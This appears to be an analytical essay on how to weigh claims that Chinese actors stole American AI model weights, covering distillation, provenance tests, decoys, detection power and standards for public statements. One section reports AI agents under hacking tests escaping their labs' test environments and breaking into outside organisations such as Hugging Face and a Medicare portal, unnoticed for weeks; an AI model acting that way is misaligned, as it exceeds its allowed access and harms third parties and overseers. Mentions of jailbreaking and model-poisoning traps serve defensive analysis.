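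People sometimes blur the same distinction in reports of unauthorised access. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was investigating claims that outsiders had gained access to Mythos, a model it had shared with only about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities. If the claims are true, that was a serious failure of access control, but a person can use a model for months without obtaining a copy of it.

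In a memorandum on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, also accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking, which means wording prompts to get around a model's restrictions.

Some journalists described distillation as a break-in. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract frontier models. But a distiller with a proxy account is using the service that the company sells, even if he lied to get the account. Kratsios also wrote, according to Defense One, that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". That is true, but a copy of stolen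 weights would perform exactly as well as the original.

The word "theft" has added to the confusion. The Next Web wrote that the White House had accused China of industrial-scale theft of American AI. A bill before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would authorise sanctions over "model extraction attacks", according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The word is defensible, since the distillers broke Anthropic's terms and took something valuable. But Anthropic called distillation a widely used and legitimate method when companies apply it to their own models, and Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard practice begins. Someone who reads several headlines about stolen models may think several laboratories have had their weights stolen, when all the headlines refer to distillation.

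The accusations are not fully independent either. OpenAI and Anthropic had already told Congress what they had found, and the White House may have relied partly on the same information. Its memorandum therefore adds less to the companies' evidence than a separate investigation would, unless American intelligence had its own sources.

China rejected the accusation when American agencies repeated it in September. Some Chinese academics had already questioned the motive. A commentary from Fudan University read the memorandum as a sign of American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open-source models. That may be right, but it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's evidence, because a government can worry about a competitor and still be right about what the competitor did.

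### When the laboratories' own models got out

In several cases in 2026, the intruder was an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task on its own. Laboratories were testing their models' hacking skills, and some of the models reached real organisations. These agents were going out of a laboratory's systems rather than breaking in as a thief would, but the delays in detecting them still show how long a laboratory could fail to notice activity on its own computers.

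The longest delay with a known start date was at least six weeks. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal for Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme for older people, and OpenAI learned of it in August.

OpenAI was faster to detect its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but Hugging Face detected it first. According to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026), an agent began trying to leave OpenAI's test environment around 9 July and was in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI detected its models' activity only after the intrusion was over and the FBI knew about it, and publicly identified the models as its own on 21 July.

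Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations, beginning in April. Young (2026) noted in *Anthropic finds three hacks by its AI models after OpenAI disclosure* that this came days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic took at most from April to July to notice the earliest incident, and may have taken less, since a company may investigate before it publishes. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic told them.

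Some of this delay is weak evidence of how long a theft of weights would go unnoticed. OpenAI had instructed its models to attempt advanced attacks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, so staff would have expected signs of hacking in the test environment. The same signs on a computer that stores weights should cause alarm, and a laboratory presumably watches such computers more closely.

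But a thief who copies weights also has to get them out of the network. OpenAI meant the test environment to be isolated from the internet, so any connection to an outside company was a sign of a problem, whatever the agents had been told to attempt. OpenAI missed that sign for days, which is some evidence that its monitoring of outgoing connections was weak, at least in that part of its network. A large model's weights are far larger than an agent's commands, so a monitor that looks for unusually large transfers might miss the agent and still catch the thief.

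The victims' experience is closer to the problem of detecting an inbound thief. Hugging Face caught its intruder within days, but that intruder was very noisy. The company described tens of thousands of automated actions, which a patient spy would avoid. We don't know what defences the two organisations that missed Anthropic's models had, and those organisations may have had nothing to do with AI. Applying a one-in-three detection rate from these cases to a frontier laboratory would be a mistake.

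### From detected cases to undetected ones

The record suggests a low chance of detecting an employee who copies documents slowly, at least at Google in 2022 and 2023. It would be rash to estimate that chance from Ding's case alone, because even a company that catches most such employees early will miss a few, and those few have time to take a thousand files and end up in federal court. If Google stopped another employee on his first day of copying, it may simply have dismissed him. Public cases therefore leave out some early detections as well as the thefts that nobody discovered, whose absence also distorts dwell-time figures.

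The record contains no confirmed theft of model weights from which to estimate detection power. It also contains no measured failure to detect one, such as a published test in which a red team copied a frontier model's weights without the laboratory's staff noticing. In September 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI and reached private code as part of security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). This shows that outsiders could get in, but to measure detection power, the company would also have to record whether its staff noticed the testers, and how soon.

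Without that figure, nobody can get from the number of detected thefts to the number of undetected ones. If a company's detection power is d and it has caught k thieves, the number it missed should be roughly:

missed = k × (1 − d) / d

Suppose a company caught five employees who were copying secrets. If it had an 80% chance of catching each thief, it probably missed about one more. At 50% it probably missed about five, and at 10% about 45. The five catches are compatible with all these totals. If the company caught nobody, the same calculation estimates that it missed nobody, for any chance above zero, but that estimate is nearly worthless when the chance is low. A company with a 10% chance of catching each thief would miss all of five thieves about 59% of the time.

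Biologists have the same problem when they count animals they can't all see, and their solution could work for some of these cases. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later check how many animals in a second catch are marked. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI separately searched for companies that had distilled both their models. Anthropic found ten, OpenAI found eight, and four were on both lists. OpenAI found 40% of the companies on Anthropic's list, so its eight are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 20. Together they found 14, which leaves about six that neither found.

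The estimate is reliable only if the searches are independent. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, which is sensible for defence but puts the same names on both lists and makes the estimate of undetected distillers too low. Distillers who are hard for one company to spot are probably hard for the other, which also lowers the estimate. The companies could reduce the first problem by exchanging their lists only after each had finished its own search. The method would be harder to use for stolen weights, because a thief who robs one laboratory may never target another. A single laboratory could still apply it by having two teams search separately, one through network traffic and the other through file access records.

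## What evidence would count for or against a claimed theft of model weights

Before two teams search a laboratory's records, somebody has to tell them what to look for. People who say that China has stolen American AI may mean any of five things:

- Chinese spies have tried to get into a laboratory.
- They have got into its network.
- They have learned some of its algorithmic secrets.
- They have copied its model weights.
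- Somebody in China is using the copied weights.

Each of these would leave different traces, and different people could see them.

| Claim | Traces to expect if it is true | Who could see them | How soon | How much their absence should count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Deceptive emails, scans, approaches to staff | Security staff, email providers, the FBI | Days or weeks | A lot, but laboratories have already seen attempts |
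| Network access | Odd logins, new devices, unfamiliar programs | The laboratory, outside investigators, other victims | Days to years | As much as the detection power of the search allows |
| Theft of algorithmic secrets | Copied documents, or an unpublished method in a Chinese model | The laboratory, researchers who read Chinese papers | Months, or never | Very little, because a conversation leaves no record |
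| Theft of weights | Very large transfers, unexplained reading of weight files, a missing drive | The laboratory and its cloud provider | Hours if someone is watching, otherwise until the logs expire | Quite a lot if the laboratory has measured its searches |
| Use of stolen weights | Related weights in a published model, or intercepted talk about it | The weights' owner, intelligence agencies | Soon after publication, or never if the use is secret | A lot against open use by a company, very little against secret use by the state |

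Nobody can use stolen weights unless somebody stole them, so use can't be more probable than theft. If there is a 60% chance that spies are in a laboratory's network, a 30% chance that spies in the network copied the weights, and a 50% chance that China is using the weights if spies copied them, the chance of all three is only 9%. An employee who already has access could also steal the weights, and the 9% doesn't include that possibility.

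### Comparing the weights of two models

A provenance test is a statistical test of whether one model's weights came from another's. It is possible because training starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the model works well. Someone who copies a finished model and trains it further starts from the copied numbers instead, and much of the original pattern survives.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models began from separate random numbers. They compare hidden units, the small parts of a model's layer that each have their own row of weights. For two models of the same design, the test goes as follows:

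1. Take the same layer from both models.
2. Pair each unit in the first model with a similar unit in the second, using every unit once and making the pairs as similar as possible overall.
3. Check whether the pairs keep their original order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2 and so on.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability that unrelated models would keep the order at least this well by chance.
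5. Do the same for the other layers and combine the results.

The order of the units is informative because nothing in the training determines which unit will do which job. Two models that learn the same things from different random starts will have similar units in different places. Even with ten units, a random pairing would match the original order about once in 3.6 million tries, and real layers have thousands of units.

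Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 public models and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. The p-values for these pairs were too small for the computer to store. In one related pair, the developer had trained the copy on another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), more than a third as many as were used to train the original. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was related to Meta's Llama 2.

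Chinese and American developers train on much of the same internet text, so a test for shared weights would be useless if it also flagged models that only shared training data. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test did not flag them.

A thief can defeat this first version by shuffling the units, which doesn't change the model's behaviour, so the researchers built a second version. Each unit in many modern models has two sets of weights, and a thief has to shuffle both in the same way or the model stops working properly. The second version pairs the units of the two models twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. It also works on models of different designs. When the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch to hide the connection between two models, the test still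 found it. They can't prove that its results are exact p-values, but the results behaved as p-values should on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

Distillation would not explain a match between two models' weights, because a distilled model starts from its own random weights and Zhu and colleagues count it as independent. A match is therefore much better evidence of copied weights than any similarity between the models' answers. But it doesn't show which model came first, or whether both came from a third model.

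### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei published a model called Pangu Pro MoE and said it had trained the model from scratch. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Qwen2.5-14B, a model that another Chinese company, Alibaba, had already published.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler comparison than Zhu's. The researchers calculated how widely the weights spread around their average in each of the four main matrices of every layer's attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates words to one another. This gave them four curves for each model, showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. They then calculated how closely the curves of two models rise and fall together. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, where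 1 would be a perfect match. Most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

Huawei's laboratory denied the accusation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). HonestAGI had also found a line in Huawei's code crediting the copyright to the Qwen team, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in TMTPost. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that the laboratory said it had used other developers' open-source code under the usual rules. That could well explain the line, because a developer can borrow the code that runs a model and still train the weights independently.

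The correlation is harder to explain away, but its strength as evidence depends on how often unrelated models score as high. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, report that this method was 99.6% accurate on a standard set of models, but in *Who Built This Model?* (2026) it gave high scores even to unrelated models. If that second result is typical, 0.927 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Yoon and colleagues themselves found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, where some similarity is natural.

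The strength of this evidence also depends on how the researchers came to compare these two models. Their widest comparison covered twelve models, so Pangu had eleven possible matches. If each unrelated model had a 5% chance of scoring 0.927 or more, and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of the eleven reached that score by luck. If the researchers suspected Qwen2.5-14B from the start, the chance of a lucky match would be only 5%, and the result would be much stronger evidence that the models are related.

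Almost everyone in the dispute was anonymous or had an interest in it. The author reportedly claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, covered further allegations from whistle-blowers in *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags*. HonestAGI's analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder noted that an archived copy remained.

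Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, complain that no neutral party was able to rerun the numbers. They built a public tool for such disputes that compares a model with a library of others. In their trial it correctly identified the parent of all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with the wrong parent. That is a good result, though with 107 comparisons the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%. The tool missed one real descendant, SOLAR-10.7B, because its makers had added layers. So a provenance test that finds no match can also be wrong, and its ability to detect copying depends on how the copier changed the model.

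Huawei was accused of lying about its own work, not of theft, because Alibaba had already made Qwen's weights public. The same comparison could expose a theft if a Chinese company published a model built from secret American weights.

### Weights that only their owner can compare

Outsiders can't run Zhu's test on a claimed theft from OpenAI or Anthropic because they don't have the company's weights. Whenever a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, OpenAI could compare them with its own without asking anyone's permission. It could also let a government laboratory repeat the comparison, so the public wouldn't have to rely on OpenAI's word.

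A match would still need careful reading, because two descendants of the same open model would match each other, and American companies also build on Chinese models, which is usually legal. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that answers from a model the American company Writer markets as its own were statistically indistinguishable from those of an open Qwen model. There may be an innocent explanation. If a company like that found its weights in a new Chinese release, it would have to rule out a shared ancestor before accusing anybody of theft.

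If the Chinese developer keeps its weights private too, the American company can examine only the suspect model's answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes one way to test them. A model tends to memorize best the documents it was trained on last. The owner knows the order of the documents in its own model's training, and checks whether the suspect model's memorization follows the same order. An unrelated developer would have no reason to produce that pattern. The test requires either many answers from the suspect model or several newly trained models for comparison.

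Other tests of answers are easier to run but more easily give wrong results. The method in *One Token Is Enough* has an error rate of about 7% when set to produce false matches and missed matches equally often, so a laboratory that screened 100 unrelated services would expect about seven false matches. Heavy retraining can also hide a real connection. One of Nvidia's models is a documented descendant of Llama, but its answers looked more like Qwen's. A distilled model also imitates its teacher's answers, so the distillation campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported should produce similar answers whether or not anyone has copied weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) distinguishes copied models from distilled ones, but its method requires both sets of weights.

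A thief who understands these tests can easily evade them by running the stolen model, collecting its answers and training a new model on them. The new model would start from its own random weights, so no comparison of weights would link it to the stolen one. A laboratory that finds no match in any published Chinese model has therefore tested only for fairly careless use of stolen weights.

Provenance tests on model weights do not detect the theft of algorithmic secrets. A Chinese developer that learns an American training method still starts from its own random initial weights, so any such test would find its model independent. Since the developer might have invented the same method itself, investigators would do better to look for details that nobody would arrive at independently, such as an arbitrary setting or a mistake that did not affect the result.

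### Decoys

A laboratory can also plant a decoy for thieves. It might put a large file named after an unreleased model beside the real weights, tell the few people who maintain the server to leave it alone, and set an alarm to go off when anyone opens it. Since honest staff have no reason to touch the file, false alarms should be rare. A decoy password works similarly, because anyone who tries it must have got it from somewhere they shouldn't have been.

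Decoys can catch leaks of algorithmic secrets too. A laboratory can give five teams descriptions of a training method, each with a different harmless error. If one of the errors appears in a Chinese paper, the laboratory knows roughly where the leak was. This is one of the few tests that would work when someone passes on a secret in conversation, though only if they repeat the error.

Developers can even put a decoy into the model itself by training it to give a peculiar answer to a secret question. They can then ask any suspect model the same question. In 2024, an accidental decoy helped expose a copied model. The Llama3-V project had claimed the model as its own work, but investigators showed that it was largely a copy of MiniCPM, an earlier model. Part of the evidence, which Zhang and Goldstein describe, came from questions about rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones, which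 few other models would have learned to read.

A decoy is much less useful once the thief knows about it. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that code leaked from Anthropic revealed a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, expected Chinese developers to have noticed it. If they now avoid the trap, an untouched decoy is weaker evidence against theft than it was before the leak. The strength of that evidence also depends on how likely a thief would be to touch the file. Someone who copies a whole folder will take the decoy, while an employee who knows which file is real will leave it.

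### Traffic records and mock thefts

Model weights are large, but a thief can send them over the network slowly. Copying a model with a trillion one-byte weights over 90 days means sending about 11 gigabytes a day. At the federal agency that CISA's red team broke into, the monitoring missed 8 gigabytes in a single afternoon. The same traffic would be much more noticeable from a server that normally sends out almost nothing, so the records from the machines that hold the weights are the most worth keeping, and for longer than 90 days.

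Traffic records can't reveal a theft in which someone carries the weights out on a drive. A laboratory can use mock thefts to measure how often a search of these records detects thefts across both routes. Suppose testers copy a dummy file as large as the real weights ten times, five over the network and five onto a drive. The staff who read the records notice four of the network thefts and none of the others. The search's measured power, or chance of detecting a theft, is 40%, provided that real thieves would also split evenly between the two routes.

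Ten attempts are too few for a precise figure, since four detections are compatible with a true detection power anywhere from about 12% to 74%. A patient spy may also do better than the testers, so the 40% is best treated as optimistic. Still, the laboratory now has a number that it chose before the real search and would find hard to justify lowering afterwards.

### Intercepts and defectors

If the Chinese state used stolen weights only inside its secret agencies, an American laboratory could find evidence of the theft but probably not of the use. American intelligence might find evidence of the use from intercepted messages between the people who run the model, or from a defector who had worked with it.

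A defector's story alone would be only moderately strong evidence, since he may have heard it from someone else or may want to please the officials interviewing him. It would be very strong if he also brought a fragment of the weights. A few hundred consecutive numbers from the middle of a matrix would fit on a sheet of paper, and the owner could check them against its own copy in minutes. Nobody could produce them by chance, so a match would show that the weights had left the laboratory, though it wouldn't prove his account of who stole them or what China did with them.

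The absence of intercepts is much harder to interpret. It counts against a claimed theft if US agencies read most of the relevant Chinese communications, but not if they have no access to them, and outsiders rarely know which is the case.

### What continued distillation suggests

Chinese companies have continued to distill American models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three American agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. People who doubt that the companies have the weights can point to this, because a company with its own copy of a model would have little need to query it through false accounts.

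Evidence of distillation alone would not support doubts about a claimed theft of weights. Toner (2026) noted in written testimony to the Senate that Google distils its cheaper Flash models from its own larger ones. A Chinese company with stolen weights could likewise distil a smaller model from them on its own computers.

The other reading is that the Chinese state has the weights and has not told the companies. Sharing them would risk exposing the theft. Several of the companies publish their models' weights, so an American laboratory might recognise its own work in the next release, and the spies would lose their access. Company staff also change jobs and talk to journalists. A state that wanted the model for hacking would also gain little from sharing it.

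If companies continue to distill a model through false accounts, that is good evidence that they lack its weights but almost no evidence about whether the state has them. Suppose a company with the weights would still use false accounts 20% of the time, and a company without them 90% of the time. Someone who initially saw a 20% chance that the companies had the weights should then lower it to about 5%. But if only the state had the weights, the companies would still distill perhaps 85% of the time, so a 20% belief that the state secretly has them should fall only to about 19%.

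This doesn't make the second reading likely, since its supporters still need evidence of a theft. There is also weak evidence against it in SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models to power military AI* (2026), which covers a claim that Chinese military systems rely on distillation. If that is right, at least some of the armed forces apparently don't have the original weights, though a secret agency that has them may not share them with other agencies, just as it may not share them with companies.

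Lohn's testimony includes arguments on both sides. China blocks American AI services and worries about what foreign developers may have hidden in their models, so it might hesitate to depend on a stolen one. Chinese models have also tended to stay about half a year behind the leading American ones. A Chinese company with the latest American weights could close that gap at once, so the gap is modest evidence that Chinese companies don't have them, though it would also fit a theft of six-month-old weights.

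Lohn thinks the motives for theft are growing, and gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Chinese companies can't distil a model they can't query, so he says that if China wants to know what such a model can do, it has to steal it. Continued distillation of older, public models is therefore no evidence about whether someone has stolen an unreleased one.

### An example with invented numbers

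Suppose an official gives a 30% chance that a state copied a particular model's weights in the first half of the year. The laboratory then searches its outbound-traffic records for the whole period, using a method that caught 40% of the mock thefts, and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a theft, 30 to 70, fall to 60% of what they were, and the probability drops to about 20%.

A second team, which has not seen the first team's work, checks who read the weight files. This check has a 30% chance of detecting a theft, however the thief got the weights out, so the two searches are independent. The second team also finds nothing, and the probability of theft falls to 15%.

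| What the official knows | Detection power | Chance of a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Before any search | – | 30% |
| Nothing in the traffic records | 40% | 20% |
| Nothing in the file-access records either | 30% | 15% |

If she had relied instead on a search with a power of 5%, finding nothing would have left her estimate of the probability of theft at 29%. Comparing the weights with every published Chinese model might be such a search, because a careful thief would never publish a recognisable copy. She could truthfully announce that the comparison found no match, but that should hardly reassure her.

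The uncertainty about the mock thefts makes a substantial difference to her estimate. After the first search, it should be 27% instead of 20% if the search's true power was 12%, and 10% if it was 74%. She could narrow the range with more mock thefts, which would probably be cheaper than another full investigation.

She should also decide beforehand what would make her more worried. Suppose she thinks somebody would open a decoy file in half of all thefts and only 2% of the time otherwise. If somebody opens it, the odds of a theft are multiplied by 25, and her estimate rises from 15% to about 82%. Good evidence of a theft can and should raise her estimate even after two searches have found nothing.

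### Comparing the explanations

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses for problems of this kind. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) he advised analysts to list every reasonable explanation and the evidence, then ask how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Analysts usually start with the explanation they favour and collect whatever agrees with it. Heuer wanted them to look for evidence that would be surprising under some explanations but not others. A fever, for example, shows that a patient is ill but doesn't help much in deciding which illness he has.

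Applied to stolen weights, the method might give a table like this one:

| Evidence | Nobody in China has the weights | Chinese companies have them | Only the Chinese state has them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China wants American AI | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| A weak search finds nothing | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Companies distil through false accounts | Expected | Surprising | Expected |
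| The owner finds no match in published Chinese models | Expected | Somewhat surprising | Expected |
| Somebody opens a decoy weight file | Very surprising | Unsurprising | Unsurprising |
| A defector brings a genuine fragment | Almost impossible | Possible | Possible |

The first and last columns are the same until the fifth row, so no amount of evidence like that in the first four rows would show whether the state has the weights. China's motive raises the prior probability of theft, but citing it again after setting the prior adds no further evidence.

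Heuer also warned against rejecting an explanation merely because there is no evidence for it yet. If an adversary has planned a deception well, for example, an analyst shouldn't expect to come across signs of it, so he should keep the possibility open at least until he has searched systematically and found none. This advice resembles the manufacturer's argument about the missing thieves, but Heuer was telling analysts to keep a hypothesis on the list, not to believe it more because they had found nothing.

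The analyst chooses the explanations and fills in the table, so a biased analyst can produce a biased table. Counting the rows would also be a mistake, because several may come from the same report. The table is better used to find the next useful search, in this case one that could set off a decoy alarm or reveal a large transfer.

### Rules for public claims

American intelligence agencies already have rules for stating uncertain conclusions. The best known are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), issued by the director of national intelligence. It requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, to separate what they know from what they assume, and to consider alternatives. It also defines probability terms numerically, so that "unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "almost certainly" means 95% to 99%.

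Gladstone, as a private firm, needn't follow the directive and did not say that it had. But a reader who knows the directive's scale would take Gladstone's "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" as a claim of at least 95%, far more than "we should assume" requires. On the same scale, the official in the worked example would have started at "unlikely" and ended at 15%, which is "very unlikely".

"Cannot be ruled out" does not belong on the scale, because it is true of nearly everything. An official who uses the phrase should also say how probable she thinks the theft is. Otherwise newspapers will supply their own probability, as they did when Comey said that a break-in on Clinton's email was "possible". Companies that announce "no evidence of access" should likewise say what they searched and how likely the search was to detect access if it had occurred.

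Under ICD 203, analysts should also identify, where appropriate, indicators that would change how uncertain they are. For a claimed theft, analysts should name at least one indicator that would lower their confidence before anyone looks for it. An analyst who can name only indicators that would raise it is in the same position as Warren in 1942, who treated the absence of sabotage as evidence that it was being planned.

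The directive says little about how likely a search was to succeed, so a claim about stolen weights needs one further rule: state the detection power, and say how anyone measured it. A good public statement from the official might read:

> We think it very unlikely, at about 15%, that a foreign state copied this model's weights between January and June. Two separate searches found nothing. In tests, the first caught four of ten mock thefts and the second caught three. We would lower our estimate if a third search, now under way, also found nothing. We would raise it sharply if anyone used one of our planted passwords.

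The statement names one of the five claims, a model and a period. People who disagree can say which number they think is wrong. A large part of the statement's value is that it would be embarrassing to abandon later without explaining why.

Statements about positive evidence need similar care. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" another's, and it shows the scores of unrelated models alongside the result. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy, and a government considering sanctions should probably take the same view.

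### The objections that this is too open and too slow

An intelligence officer could object that she can't follow these rules without helping the thief. He learns which route is safest if she publishes the detection power of each search, and he stops using a line if she reveals what an intercept from it contained. She is right about those details, but the statement above omits where the decoys are and how the searches work, and she could replace the exact power with a range. She could also give the full figures, and her list of what would change her mind, to a congressional committee before the search begins, so that it could later check whether she had kept to them.

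Partial disclosure can work for technical evidence too. The researchers who developed the training-order test suggest that a company could reveal only the order in which its model was trained on Wikipedia articles, and let an outside examiner run the test on that part. Lohn suggests that CISA might be able to direct AI companies to report breaches, so that the government would at least know how many known cases haven't been made public.

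Some evidence will still have to stay secret. The public can't weigh that evidence and can only judge the people who have seen it, by how often their earlier claims turned out to be true. An official with secret evidence may reasonably be 80% confident that the theft happened while an outsider stays at 30%. But it isn't reasonable for her to ask the outsider to accept the 80% figure because public searches found nothing.

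Under these rules, a laboratory or a government can act without proof of a theft. This answers the other objection, that waiting for proof would give China years to use the model. A laboratory should change its passwords even when the probability of theft is very small, because doing so takes little effort. Lohn wants Congress to demand assurances that AI companies can protect their technology before helping them with energy, money or lighter regulation. That makes sense even for someone who thinks no weights have ever been stolen.

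Punishing another country requires a higher probability of theft. Suppose a government thinks wrongly sanctioning China would do three times as much harm as rightly sanctioning it would do good. It should impose sanctions only if it considers the theft more than 75% likely. At 30% it should keep looking for evidence, which need not take years. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares a small published model with its library in about two minutes. A laboratory could plant decoys this week and run ten mock thefts within a month or two, while tightening its security regardless.
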